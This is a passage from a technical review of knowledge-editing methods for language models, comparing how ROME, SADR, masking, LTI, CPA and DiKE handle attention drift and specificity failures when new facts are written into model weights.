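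Wang and colleagues compare their rule only with restraining every head, so the comparison supports selecting which heads to restrain more than it supports this particular rule. A cap for each head, based on that head's original weight, would have caught head 1. A rule based on the largest rises would match the correlations more closely, because the largest rise in any head predicted errors on distracting prompts better than the sum of the rises across heads did.

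### How strong the penalty should be

On a random sample of 500 facts, changing $\gamma$ by a factor of 16 made almost no difference:

| $\gamma$ | Paraphrase | Relation | Distract Neighborhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (ordinary ROME) | 99.0 | 13.2 | 31.5 |
| 0.005 | 95.6 | 33.8 | 49.1 |
| 0.02 | 95.2 | 34.1 | 49.9 |
| 0.04 | 95.6 | 34.1 | 50.7 |
| 0.08 | 96.0 | 34.1 | 50.8 |

This is convenient in practice, since users don't have to tune $\gamma$ precisely. Wang and colleagues explain the stability by the selection rule, and the explanation is plausible. Once every head is at or below its cap, the penalty is zero, and multiplying it by a larger number changes nothing. (With SADR, the Relation Score in this sample is about 6 points higher than on the full test set, somewhat more than one would expect from a random draw, so the exact level is less certain than the flat trend.)

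The Relation Score stays at about 34 even when the penalty is 16 times as strong, while the unedited GPT-J scores 79.7 on the full test set. The remaining failures are therefore more likely to come from what SADR leaves unrestricted than from weak enforcement. SADR doesn't restrict drift on other prompts, drift below the cap, or the content of the edited vector. The earlier patches suggest that drift on the test prompts still matters, because restoring attention there sharply reduced the new object's probability on the Relation task. To restrict that drift, the penalty would probably have to include some prompts about other attributes of the subject.

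### Does longer optimization explain the gains?

Wang and colleagues ran ROME with SADR for 80 optimization steps on all five models, but ran ordinary ROME for only 20. They say SADR needs more steps because its penalty slows convergence. They also used a validation set to choose SADR's settings from three step counts and four values of $\gamma$, but kept the original ROME paper's settings for ordinary ROME. Either difference could favor SADR even if its penalty did nothing useful.

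To compare the methods more fairly, they took 500 facts and varied the settings of ordinary ROME on GPT-J. They tried 7 to 120 steps, learning rates from 0.05 to 0.4, and weights from 0.1 to 5 (normally 0.0625) on the KL term that keeps the model's predictions after "Eiffel Tower is a" stable. Each setting involves a tradeoff between edit success and specificity. For example, fewer steps produce a weaker edit that does less harm. For SADR, they varied $\gamma$. They measured both edit success and specificity by average probabilities, which respond more to small changes than the two-way scores do.

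At similar levels of edit success, SADR preserved more of the correct answers than any of the three adjustments. Longer optimization alone can't explain the improvement, since ordinary ROME ran for up to 120 steps in this test. A weaker edit can't explain it either, because reducing the learning rate or the number of steps would then have worked equally well. However, the curves vary one setting at a time, so they don't rule out a combination that comes closer to SADR, such as many steps at a low learning rate with a strong KL term.

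Some of the main results also use equal step counts. PMET ran for 20 steps both with and without SADR on Llama2-13B and GPT-NeoX-20B, so extra steps can't have produced the gains from SADR. On Llama2-13B, SADR raised the Relation Score from 43.2 to 52.1 and the Distract Neighborhood Score from 43.3 to 50.5. On GPT-NeoX-20B, the same scores rose by 12.6 and 4.2 points. Three of these four gains are smaller than ROME's on the same models.

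### From single edits to thousands

All of these results come from single edits to models that are now old. GPT-J appeared in 2021, GPT-NeoX-20B in 2022, and the newest of the five, Llama3-8B, in 2024. Wang and colleagues leave batch editing, sequential editing and non-transformer architectures to future work.

Knowledge editing research has since moved to much larger numbers of edits. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) writes up to 10,000 facts into Llama3-8B at once and makes up to 5,000 edits in sequence, comparing its own method with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and variants of both. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) runs 10,000 sequential edits on CounterFact and zsRE. Neither paper's comparisons test SADR at that scale.

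The single-edit results may not carry over unchanged to batches. An editor can compute each target vector in a batch with SADR's penalty, but it then fits all the new facts together by least squares. The vector that the edited MLP writes at "Tower" therefore only approximates the one computed with the penalty, partly because of the other edits in the batch. Editors that change several layers add another source of error. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* points out that updates to earlier layers alter the keys and remaining corrections for later ones. A small deviation may not undo the restriction, but the penalty no longer directly controls the final result.

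Sequential editing also requires a choice of reference model. SADR takes its caps from the unedited model. After 1,000 edits, the caps could come from the original model, which would have to be kept available, or from the current one. Caps from the current model would include any drift from earlier edits. If those edits had raised attention to many subjects, the caps would rise too, and each new edit could add a little more drift without penalty.

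The problem SADR addresses seems to persist when many facts are edited together. *One Mask to Rule Them All* edited 1,000 facts at once with MEMIT in GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2 (3B) and found higher attention contributions in the layers after the edited ones, much as with single ROME edits. The rise may not all be drift, because the paper measured contributions rather than attention weights. The paper describes SADR but doesn't test it.

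SADR is also difficult to compare with newer fixes. *Causal Path Alignment* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests another way of optimizing the target vector on single edits, using models including GPT-J and two more recent Qwen2.5 models. It compares this method with two earlier remedies for the same failure, but not with SADR. The published scores are not directly comparable either, because ordinary ROME scores 52.8 on GPT-J in the paper's test of unrelated attributes but 11.9 on Wang and colleagues' Relation task. A useful comparison would run both methods on the same prompts and report the probability of the new object on reworded prompts alongside the specificity scores, since SADR loses most on that measure.

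## Whether edits can work without over-attention

With SADR, ROME still installs almost every new fact, so excess attention to the subject seems unnecessary. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov and colleagues argue nearly the opposite, that over-attention is how ROME and MEMIT edits succeed. If they are right, specificity failure is an unavoidable side effect of a working edit, and a fix that removed all the drift would also remove the new fact.

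### Why the optimizer raises attention to the subject

*Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) describes locate-then-edit methods as a two-step form of fine-tuning. Any pressure toward drift must come from the first step, the search for the target vector, because the second step only updates the weights to reproduce that vector.

Consider one head in a later layer. Let $c_j = u^{\top}W_O v_j$ be the amount by which token $j$ raises the score of "New York" per unit of attention, and let $F = \sum_j A_j c_j$ be the head's total push toward "New York". If $x$ is the vector the head reads at "Tower", and the final token's query stays fixed, the gradient of the push is

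$$\nabla_x F = A_s\,(W_O W_V)^{\top}u \;+\; A_s\,(c_s - F)\,\frac{W_K^{\top}q}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}.$$

The $W_V$ term changes what the head carries from "Tower", and the $W_K$ term changes how much attention "Tower" gets. The sign of the $W_K$ term depends on $c_s - F$, so extra attention helps only if "Tower" supports "New York" more strongly than the head's average over all tokens. At the start of the optimization, "Tower" mostly carries "Paris", so attending to it more may not help. Once the content has begun to turn toward "New York", the two terms reinforce each other, because stronger support for "New York" makes extra attention more useful, and vice versa.

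Suppose the invented head from earlier gives "Tower" a weight of 0.155 and the edited content is already 5 per unit of attention. One more unit of content raises the push from 0.78 to 0.93, while one more unit of attention score raises the weight to 0.333 and the push to 1.67. How far the vector must move to gain a unit of either depends on the head's matrices, so the two changes aren't equally easy in every head. But the softmax exponentiates the score, which makes raising attention an efficient way to gain probability when the head isn't yet attending heavily to the subject. This advantage shrinks as the weight approaches 1, when the head attends to little else.

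Wang and colleagues call this a shortcut. The optimizer shapes the subject's vector so that attention heads readily prioritize it, which in their view hard-codes the new fact into the forward pass without really integrating it into the model's knowledge.

Gradient measurements by Liu and colleagues in *Causal Path Alignment* also suggest that the loss leaves the route open. For 100 edits on GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5-7B, they calculated the length of the loss gradient at every hidden vector after the edited layer, during the first epoch of the optimization. Apart from the final output token, the gradient peaked at the last token of the subject and the last token of the relation, so the loss is sensitive to both from the beginning. But these measurements can't show how much of the gradient comes through attention, because its length at "Tower" combines the content term and the attention term.

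### Blocking the gradient through attention weights

Wang and colleagues tested the shortcut account on 100 facts in GPT-2 XL. They used their variant of ROME, which removes the attention term by blocking gradients through the attention weights.

Under ordinary ROME, the new object's probability after an edit averages above 95%. In the blocked version, the probabilities split into two clusters, one very high and one very low. Wang and colleagues called facts with a probability above 95% easy to edit and those below it hard, and the two groups were roughly equal in size.

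| Facts | Editor | Editing prompt | Reworded prompts | Distract Neighborhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | none | 18.0 | 20.0 | 56.0 |
| Easy | ROME | 100.0 | 100.0 | 16.0 |
| Easy | ROME, gradients blocked | 100.0 | 91.0 | 40.3 |
| Hard | none | 14.3 | 13.6 | 54.5 |
| Hard | ROME | 98.4 | 90.9 | 9.0 |
| Hard | ROME, gradients blocked | 71.4 | 77.2 | 37.7 |

The 100% success on easy facts is true by construction. A fact counts as easy only if the new object's probability exceeded 0.95 in this run, which leaves less than 0.05 for the true object, so the new object is always the more probable of the two. The rise in specificity on the same facts, from 16.0 to 40.3, is a real finding, and it recovers about 61% of what ordinary ROME had lost. For roughly half the facts, then, ordinary ROME relied on attention that wasn't needed to answer the editing prompt. Success on reworded prompts fell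 by 9 points.

On hard facts, success fell from 98.4% to 71.4%. Specificity rose here too, by 28.7 points, but part of that gain probably comes from edits that didn't take. A new fact that the model hasn't learned can't intrude on other answers. If the two groups are equal in size, overall success fell from about 99% to 86%, which means that blocking the gradient cost about one edit in seven. (The 86% also includes hard facts whose new object is more probable than the true one without being likely in absolute terms.)

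Wang and colleagues then compared the two versions fact by fact. The amount of drift under ordinary ROME correlated at 0.748 with difficulty, defined as one minus the new object's probability in the blocked run. With 100 edits, the 95% interval is about 0.65 to 0.82. So ordinary ROME tends to shift attention most for the facts that are hardest to install through content alone. This looks like evidence that some edits depend partly on drift.

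Difficulty here is a result of the experiment, though, and nobody has shown that it is a property of the facts themselves. A different learning rate or more optimization steps could move a fact from one group to the other. Wang and colleagues do not report how many steps the blocked version ran for, and some of the hard facts may only have needed more. SADR, which also makes the optimization harder, usually ran for four times as many steps as ordinary ROME.

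Some facts may be hard because the relevant heads barely attend to the subject in the prompt. Both terms of the gradient contain the factor $A_s$, the attention that "Tower" already receives, so when $A_s$ is small, even strong content has little effect. To produce a push of 3.93, a head that gives "Tower" a weight of 0.155 needs a content of about 25 per unit of attention, while a head with a weight of 0.01 needs 393. Wang and colleagues don't report the original attention weights for the two groups, so this explanation remains untested.

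Blocking the gradient doesn't hold attention steady, and the optimizer can't correct an accidental change. Suppose the content reaches 5 but the subject's attention score falls from 1 to 0. The weight drops from 0.155 to 0.063, and the push shrinks from 0.78 to 0.32. An edit that fails this way has less than the normal amount of attention, so we can't tell from its failure whether it needed more than the normal amount. Easy facts also still score about 16 points lower than in the unedited model, and this remaining specificity loss could come from accidental drift, the edited content, or both.

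### One mask for thousands of edits

Holmov and colleagues approach the question from the other end and ask what they must remove to undo an edit. They train a binary mask $B$, a matrix of ones and zeros the same size as the edited MLP matrix, and multiply the two entry by entry, so that the layer uses $\hat W \odot B$. A zero deletes a weight. One mask has to serve for all edits. During training, the researchers insert the weights of one edited model after another and adjust only the mask, to minimize

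$$\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}} + \max(0,\ \rho - 0.10) + \max\!\big(0,\ 3 - [\log P(o_{\text{true}}) - \log P(o_{\text{new}})]\big),$$

where $\rho$ is the share of weights deleted. The KL term, weighted by $\beta$, keeps the masked model's predictions close to those of the unedited model. The last term disappears once the original object is about 20 times as probable as the new one.

For ROME, the mask was trained on 3,000 single edits covering ten relations and tested on 1,700 other edits with the same relations. For MEMIT, 1,000 facts were written at once, and a mask was trained on one of the edited layers and tested on a different batch of 1,000. An edit counts as reversed if the original object is again more probable than the new one.

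| Editor | Model | Weights deleted in the layer | Unseen edits reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% |
| ROME | LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 10.0% | 79% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 (7B) | 15.3% | 68% |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% |
| MEMIT | LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 8.8% | 78% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 (7B) | 7.9% | 70% |

Without the mask, the edited models favored the original object on between 0% and 7.2% of the edited facts. The 82% for GPT-2 XL may be close to the maximum, since the unedited GPT-2 XL in Wang and colleagues' experiment already favored the new object on 14–18% of facts. The mask also reverses 77% of ROME edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in LLaMA-3.2 on ten relations absent from its training.

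The mask does this without breaking the model. In GPT-2 XL, the masked model's most likely word matches the unedited model's on 77% of the unseen edits. ROME raised average perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, from 17.8 to 44.5, and the mask lowers it to 25.7. A mask trained on other facts could hardly supply the right answer to each new prompt, so the original answers must survive somewhere in the edited model. This agrees with *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025), which identifies later attention heads that still carry the original fact to the last token.

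These results are good evidence that ROME edits share something beyond the individual facts. Holmov and colleagues say that this is over-attention. They base this on a decomposition of the answer's score into contributions from each attention layer and each MLP.

In GPT-2 XL, the edited MLP's contribution to the answer rises 35-fold, from 0.13 to 4.55, and large attention contributions follow in the layers after it. In LLaMA-3.2, the contribution at the edited layer rises modestly, and the attention contributions jump only in layers 19 to 21. This difference in timing may reflect which layers were edited. The study's MEMIT edits cover layers 13 to 17 in GPT-2 XL but layers 4 to 8 in LLaMA-3.2. According to Meng and colleagues, GPT-2 XL's MLP outputs begin to switch from acting as keys to acting as values at about layer 18. Later attention heads may be able to use the output of an edit near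 that layer directly, while the output of an earlier edit may need more processing first.

In both models, the MLPs beyond the edited layer contribute broadly similar amounts for new and original facts, except for a late spike in LLaMA-3.2. The mask brings the attention contributions back toward normal and also removes the late spike. Holmov and colleagues conclude that the mask works by eliminating over-attention.

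The LLaMA-3.2 figures are weaker evidence than those for GPT-2 XL. After ROME edits, the study reports an average probability for the new object of only 0.0002, whereas Wang and colleagues found 98% on Llama3-8B. Perhaps the study scored a form of the word that the model would never write next, such as one without its leading space. Comparisons between two such tiny probabilities may still show the direction of an effect correctly.

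### What the mask takes away

The attention claim is based on attention contributions, which can rise when the content changes, even if heads don't attend to it more strongly. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer writes a much stronger signal into the residual stream before any later head reads it, so contributions would probably rise with or without drift.

The mask can't separate these possibilities either, because it weakens or changes the edited signal before it reaches the later attention heads. In GPT-2 XL, it removes the spike at the edited MLP along with the attention contributions downstream. Isolating the effect of attention would require leaving the edited MLP alone and restoring the attention weights, as Wang and colleagues did on the specificity prompts.

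It isn't even clear that the mask mainly removes the edit. Write $\Delta W = \hat W - W$ for the edit's change to the weights, and let $R$ be the matrix with a one wherever the mask has a zero. For any key $k$,

$$(\hat W \odot B)\,k = \hat W k - (\Delta W \odot R)\,k - (W \odot R)\,k .$$

The $\Delta W$ term undoes part of the edit, and the $W$ term deletes weights that the model had before the edit. Holmov and colleagues report that the update in GPT-2 XL has a magnitude of 18.47 overall and 1.85 at the masked positions. If these are ordinary matrix norms, the masked positions hold about 1% of the update's squared size, although they make up 10% of the matrix. For LLaMA-3.2, the magnitudes are 3.91 and 0.57, and the same calculation gives about 2%. The mask thus misses the largest changes, leaves nearly all of the edit in place, and mostly deletes weights that the model already had.

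Their tests of simpler pruning rules support the same conclusion. When they selected weights by size after the edit, setting those weights to zero reversed far more edits than restoring their original values. This suggests that zeroing does more than remove the edit's changes, since restoring should otherwise have worked at least as well. They don't report this comparison for the trained mask, where it would be most informative.

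So the mask probably works largely by adding its own counter-signal. For a single fixed change to work against thousands of different edits, their target vectors would have to share some feature that it cancels or disrupts. That feature could attract attention, but it could also be an unusually strong signal, or a direction that later heads turn into confident answers at any attention weight. The existence of a shared feature is well supported, but its link to attention is an inference.

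To test whether edits need the structure the mask targets, Holmov and colleagues kept the mask active while ROME made new edits. Success fell from 98% to 38%, with similar drops across relations. They infer that edits can't succeed without that structure.

But the masked layer is still able to return any target vector. For output dimension $i$, it needs weights that satisfy

$$\sum_j B_{ij}\,\hat W_{ij}\,k^*_j = v^*_i ,$$

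and such weights exist as long as the mask spares at least one weight whose key entry isn't zero. Even in the most heavily pruned output dimension of GPT-2 XL, the mask removes 74.6% of the weights and leaves a quarter of them. An editor that took the mask into account could therefore make the layer write exactly the same vector at "Tower" as an ordinary ROME edit does, and the later heads would respond in the same way. ROME doesn't take it into account. Its formula spreads the update over the whole matrix, and the mask then deletes part of what it wrote. That seems a sufficient explanation for many of the failures.

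The 38% success rate also suggests that edits can sometimes work around the mask. When the researchers applied the mask to finished ROME edits in GPT-2 XL, about 18% of the new facts survived. If the 38% refers to the same model, ROME does about twice as well when the mask is in place during editing.

### Attention's part in other kinds of edit

Cao and colleagues found a similar pattern of contributions in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B. They studied ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and in-context editing, which puts the new fact and some worked examples into the prompt without changing the weights. For each method, they compared the changes in contributions across about 50 successful and 50 failed edits.

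In successful edits, attention in the middle and later layers provides most of the added support for the new object. MLPs contribute very little in GPT-2 XL and a modest amount in LLaMA2-7B. Attention and MLPs in the middle layers both reduce support for the original object. Holmov and colleagues describe attention as suppressing a fact that the later MLPs still process, so the two studies differ somewhat on what the MLPs do.

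A successful edit makes the new object more probable by definition, so the contributions must rise somewhere. The analysis shows that they rise where an unedited model normally extracts an answer. If the edited model recalls "New York" through the same heads that once delivered "Paris", their contribution to "New York" will increase sharply even without over-attention. In-context editing shows the same pattern, although it edits no MLP and rewrites no vector that could attract attention. Large attention contributions therefore seem to accompany changed answers in general, so they can't by themselves identify over-attention. Holmov and colleagues do make a stricter comparison, between new facts in the edited model and original facts in the unedited one, and still find higher contributions for the new facts. But the new facts are also far more probable, averaging 0.87 in GPT-2 XL against 0.045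 for the originals, and that higher probability also requires higher contributions somewhere.

Cao and colleagues describe their attribution method as purely observational. They followed it with an intervention called MEGA, which changes no weights. For each edit, MEGA learns a transformation from activations on prompts with the old answer to activations on prompts with the new one, and applies it to chosen layers while the model runs. In GPT-2 XL, steering the attention outputs in layers 15 to 40 produced the new object on 98.3% of the edits, compared with 3.3% for steering the MLP outputs in the same layers. In LLaMA2-7B, over layers 13 to 31, the rates were 94.2% for attention and 0% for MLP.

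This is stronger evidence that the attention pathway matters, and it also bears on drift. MEGA alters an attention layer's output after the heads have computed their weights. This supplies the new content directly, so no head needs to attend more to the subject. A model can therefore produce a new fact through its attention layers without over-attention being the cause. An MLP edit is harder to make work because its content has to travel from "Tower" to the final token through whatever attention the heads give it.

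MEGA does not rewrite the subject vector, but it evidently still damages unrelated attributes of the subject. On a set of edits about well-known entities, it preserved 32% of the tested unrelated attributes in GPT-2 XL and 33% in LLaMA2-7B, compared with 27% and 53% for ROME. One possible cause is the detector that controls when the steering is applied. It relies on how close a prompt is to the edit, and a question about another attribute of the same subject may be close enough to trigger it.

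### How SADR can leave edits intact

SADR barely lowers ROME's success on the editing prompt. This doesn't refute Holmov and colleagues, because SADR still lets heads attend to the subject more than they did before the edit. It penalizes only attention above a layer's cap, which is the most that any head in the layer gave the subject before the edit, and the penalty is soft, so small excesses can remain. The result would refute them if they had claimed that heads must exceed this cap for an edit to work.

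Attention contributions can vary even more, since stronger content can make up for restrained attention. Holmov and colleagues' method might find much the same contributions in a SADR edit as in an ordinary one, and they would presumably still call it over-attention. Nobody has published that analysis. For now, SADR's success and the mask results are compatible, because they concern different quantities with the same name.

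If roughly half of all facts are hard to install in GPT-J, SADR installs nearly all of those too, whereas blocking the gradient in GPT-2 XL left more than a quarter of the hard facts uninstalled. Under SADR, the gradient still reflects how the vector affects attention, so the optimizer can prevent an accidental loss of attention to "Tower" and raise attention moderately where that helps. Most likely, many edits need some control over attention, and some need attention to rise, but few need the excess that the penalty discourages. The two experiments used different models and perhaps different numbers of steps, so a proper comparison would have to run both methods on the same facts.

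Limiting attention to the subject reduces edit success mainly on reworded prompts. With gradients blocked, easy facts kept perfect success on the editing prompt but lost 9 points on rewordings, and SADR also loses more on rewordings than on the editing prompt. This may be because a subject that attracts attention in nearly any context triggers recall of its new fact under nearly any wording. That would help the edit generalize, but it would also make the model answer "New York" when asked about the tower's color. Over-attention may therefore help the model retrieve the fact from unfamiliar phrasing, even if it isn't needed to store the fact.

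A direct test would be to hold the later heads' attention weights on the editing prompt at their original values, both while ROME optimizes the target vector and while the edited model answers. If the new object still became highly probable, drift would not be necessary for editing that fact. The experimenters would also need to report how strong the resulting vector is and how much it damages other answers.

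## Other diagnoses and the fixes they suggest

Attention drift begins with the vector that an edit writes at the subject, and that vector comes from minimizing a loss. Several researchers look for the fault in the vector or the loss. Their explanations may compete with attention drift, or they may explain how it arises. None of the main comparisons in the four studies below includes SADR, and only one of the studies bases part of its argument on attention weights, so we have to infer how the explanations fit together from what each fix does to an edit.

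### Overfitting to the new object

In *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) blame the editing objective. An editor uses a few prompts that all state one fact in the same words, and it keeps adjusting the model until the model is almost certain to output the new object. The model then tends to produce that object whenever the subject or the relation appears. In their example, an edit makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, and the edited model also names "Steve Jobs" as the college that Microsoft's founder attended.

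Their benchmark, EVOKE, contains 1,489 edits and four tasks in which the new object is the wrong answer. Its main score is the percentage of prompts on which the right answer is more probable than the new object, so higher is better (the paper's text sometimes implies the reverse). These are the results for GPT-J, with each task's closest equivalent in Wang and colleagues' tests in brackets:

| Task | Score: unedited / ROME / ROME with fix | Probability of new object (%): unedited / ROME / ROME with fix |
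|---|---|---|
| Subject Specificity (Relation) | 80.4 / 6.8 / 28.4 | 0.6 / 54.2 / 10.2 |
| Prefix Distraction (Distract Neighborhood) | 64.8 / 32.6 / 49.7 | 4.6 / 26.1 / 8.9 |
| Relation Specificity (Neighborhood) | 84.3 / 79.6 / 81.9 | 0.3 / 2.5 / 0.7 |
| Multi-hop Reasoning (none) | 94.2 / 34.9 / 69.8 | 0.3 / 41.0 / 11.1 |

Wang and colleagues found similar scores for ROME, 11.9 on the Relation task and 30.4 on distracting prompts, so two groups have found much the same failure with different test sets. The Subject Specificity scores are the least precise because that task has only 458 prompts.

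Overfitting can explain some errors that attention drift toward the subject can't. After ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-J scores only 9.7 on Relation Specificity and gives the new object an average probability of 56.5%. The prompts in this test are about other subjects and never mention the edited one, so no attention head can attend to it. ROME and MEMIT barely affect results on these prompts. Overfitting may therefore take the form of drift when an editor writes the new fact at the subject.

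Zhang and colleagues also tried standard remedies for overfitting. Editing many facts at once with MEMIT hardly helped, presumably because each fact still had only its own few prompts. Adding paraphrases of the new fact worsened every score except the one for reworded prompts. Adding five facts about other attributes of the same subject improved scores on all four tasks, which supports the earlier suspicion that SADR would do better if its penalty also covered prompts about other attributes.

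### Learning from the unedited model

Zhang and colleagues propose Learn the Inference (LTI), which uses an unedited model as a guide. An unedited model can often answer "New York" if the prompt begins with "Imagine that Eiffel Tower is located in New York." LTI searches for a vector at "Tower" that makes the model behave the same way without that sentence.

Let $c$ be that sentence, $p$ the editing prompt and $z$ the trial vector. LTI minimizes

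$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(z) \;+\; \lambda\, D\big(h_z^m(s \mid p),\, h^m(s \mid c \oplus p)\big) \;+\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid c \oplus p)\big).$$

The $\alpha$ term is ROME's usual objective of making the model predict the new object. In the $\lambda$ term, $h^m(s)$ is the vector at the subject's last token after a later layer $m$, and $D$ measures the mismatch between the two runs. The $\beta$ term compares the two predictions for the next word.

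This $\beta$ term limits how certain the edited model should become. Suppose the unedited model gives "New York" a probability of 50% after reading the extra sentence. For ROME on GPT-J, $\alpha$ is 0.0625 and $\beta$ is 0.0325, so the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ terms alone balance at a probability of about 90%. ROME's main term alone favors any increase in that probability, up to 100%.

The $\beta$ term, which limits certainty, seems to matter most. ROME with LTI performed about as badly as ordinary ROME without it, but kept part of its improvement when only the $\lambda$ term was removed. This fits the overfitting diagnosis well, but it also fits drift. An optimizer that can stop at 90% needs a smaller push toward "New York", so it can change the content at "Tower" less, draw less attention to "Tower", or both.

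The $\lambda$ term may also restrict drift. On GPT-J it acts at layer 15, just before most of the layers in which Wang and colleagues measured drift. If the two vectors matched exactly there, the heads in the next layer would compute the same attention key for "Tower" as in the unedited model with the extra sentence. LTI could therefore keep attention close to its normal pattern without a term for attention weights. Nobody has published the measurement that would confirm this. The paper appeared at the same conference as SADR, which probably explains why the two have not been compared.

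LTI may also work partly because it weakens the edit. It lowers ROME's score on reworded prompts from 99.3 to 96.3 on GPT-J, and as with SADR, the new object's probability may have fallen much more than the score did. On multi-hop prompts, LTI doubles the score from 34.9 to 69.8, but the right answer's average probability falls slightly, from 18.0% to 17.2%. The right answer comes out ahead more often because "Steve Jobs" has become less likely.

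### A target vector that bypasses the relation

Liu and colleagues, who developed Causal Path Alignment (CPA), make a narrower diagnosis. They argue that the target vector encodes the new object so directly that the relation in the prompt stops mattering. They call this the subject-dominant shortcut and define it as

$$P(o^* \mid s, r) \approx P(o^* \mid s).$$

A model that had fully learned the shortcut would answer "New York" to any question about the tower.

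Their evidence comes from causal tracing on 100 edits. They measured how much each restored MLP output helped the model recover the old object before the edit and the new object after it, then took the logarithm of the ratio. The effect rose much more at the subject's last token than at the relation's last token. In one edit, which changed Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue, the largest effect at the subject's tokens rose from about 0.2 to 0.8, while the effect at the relation's tokens stayed flat or shrank.

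Much of this follows from how ROME works. It writes the new object into an MLP output at the subject's last token, so restoring that output should bring the new object back. An ideal edit, which would make the model answer "New York" only to questions about location, would probably produce a similar trace. Tracing on the editing prompt can't show whether the relation still affects the answer, because that prompt always contains the right relation. The specificity failure itself is better evidence for the shortcut.

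The shortcut and attention drift are closely related inside a single head. The push that the head gives "New York" by reading "Tower" is

$$A_s(q)\,c_s,$$

where $q$ is the final token's query, $A_s$ the attention weight on the subject, and $c_s$ the support for "New York" per unit of attention. Since the content at "Tower" doesn't depend on the words that follow it, a relation stated after the subject can change this product only through the attention weight. The head will ignore the relation if its weight on "Tower" stays high for every query, which is attention drift, or if the content is so strong that even a small weight suffices. (Later layers can still use the relation to suppress the answer.) A shortcut is therefore something that drift could produce, though strong content could produce it too.

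CPA tries to make the relation count again by splitting the search for the target vector into two phases.

1. The editor takes the vector at the relation's last token, "in", at a layer somewhat above the edited one. In GPT-J the edit is at layer 6 and this vector is at layer 11. The editor adjusts the vector until the model predicts "New York", with a KL penalty against other changes in the prediction. The result is the relation anchor, $h_r^*$.
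2. The editor freezes the anchor and looks for a vector $v_s$ at "Tower" that makes the model produce the anchor by itself. It minimizes $\|F(v_s, p) - h_r^*\|$, where $F(v_s,p)$ is the vector that actually arises at "in" when $v_s$ is in place.

The editor then updates the weights as usual. Liu and colleagues derive the two phases from the probability of reaching both the anchor and the new object:

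$$P(o^*, h_r \mid v_s) = P(o^* \mid h_r, v_s)\,P(h_r \mid v_s) \;\rightarrow\; P(o^* \mid h_r)\,P(h_r \mid v_s).$$

The arrow represents the assumption that the subject's vector affects the answer only through the vector at "in". If so, the edit only has to add what changes a vector already carrying "is located in" into one that produces "New York". After "The color of Eiffel Tower is", the final token's vector is different, so the same addition may not produce "New York".

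The losses don't enforce the assumption, since later heads can still attend directly to "Tower", and neither phase includes a question about color. The approach could still reduce drift for a reason Liu and colleagues don't discuss. In the tower prompt, "in" is also the final token, and the second phase measures its loss at layer 11. Attracting more attention in layers 12 and above, where Wang and colleagues found the harmful drift, therefore doesn't lower that loss. Attention in those layers may still change as a side effect, and the heads in layers 7 to 11 may now attend to "Tower" more.

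Liu and colleagues tested CPA on CounterFact_RS, a version of CounterFact with prompts about other attributes of the edited subject. They drew samples of 2,000 edits and repeated the evaluation five times. The middle columns give the score on those prompts, which resemble the Relation task:

| Model | ROME | ROME with LTI | ROME with CPA | Edit success with CPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 45.7 | 57.2 | 72.2 | 98.7 |
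| GPT-J | 52.8 | 82.5 | 83.5 | 99.6 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 70.7 | 84.6 | 92.2 | 96.2 |
| Qwen2.5 (14B) | 56.9 | 78.1 | 84.5 | 99.5 |

CPA beats LTI on all four models, although by only one point on GPT-J. On EVOKE, GPT-J scores 6.1 with ROME, 32.5 with LTI and 37.3 with CPA. The ROME score is close to the Subject Specificity score for ROME in the EVOKE paper, where the unedited model scores 80.4. If the task is the same, CPA recovers less than half of the points lost with ROME.

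Both phases are necessary. With only the relation anchor, the score for other subjects dropped to about 20–35%, because the anchor also produces "New York" for the Louvre. RETS, an earlier editor that writes at the relation's last token, has a similar weakness. On Qwen2.5 (7B), it scores 42.7 on prompts about other subjects, while ROME scores 82.2. Moving an edit away from the subject can therefore replace one kind of specificity failure with another.

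CPA's main results don't include reworded prompts, where SADR loses most. A test on zsRE, whose prompts are questions, suggests that CPA may also do worse on rewordings. On GPT-J, edit success falls from 99.9 with ROME to 87.1 with CPA, and success on reworded questions falls from 94.2 to 71.0. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the form of the questions, in which the relation's last token may be a poor place for an anchor. But in a smaller test with 200 declarative prompts, anchor layers that gave better scores on other attributes also gave worse scores on rewordings. An edit that responds to a narrower range of queries may miss some queries it should cover.

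### Many attributes in one vector

In both explanations so far, the new object appears where it shouldn't. An edit might also damage the subject's other attributes. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing*, point out that a single subject vector encodes the tower's location, color, height and much else. These attributes overlap in the vector, so changing one disturbs the others.

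Their method, DiKE, learns to separate the attributes before it edits anything. From the subject's vector $h_s$ and the relation's vector $h_r$, it computes one part related to the edited fact and one unrelated part, and then reassembles the subject's vector from them:

$$z_r = f(M_1 h_s + M_2 h_r), \qquad z_u = f(M_3 h_s + M_4 h_r), \qquad \hat h_s = M_5 z_r + M_6 z_u .$$

Training adjusts the six matrices so that the model can still recall the fact to be edited when $z_r$ replaces the subject's vector, and other facts about the subject when $z_u$ replaces it. Further loss terms push $z_r$ and $z_u$ apart and keep $\hat h_s$ close to $h_s$. This training happens once, mostly on subjects that don't appear in the test edits.

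To move the tower, DiKE changes only $z_r$ until the model predicts "New York", and reassembles the vector. It also alters MEMIT's weight update $\Delta_{\text{MEMIT}}$ to protect the unrelated part:

$$\hat W = W + (M_3^{\top}M_3 + I)^{-1}\,\Delta_{\text{MEMIT}} .$$

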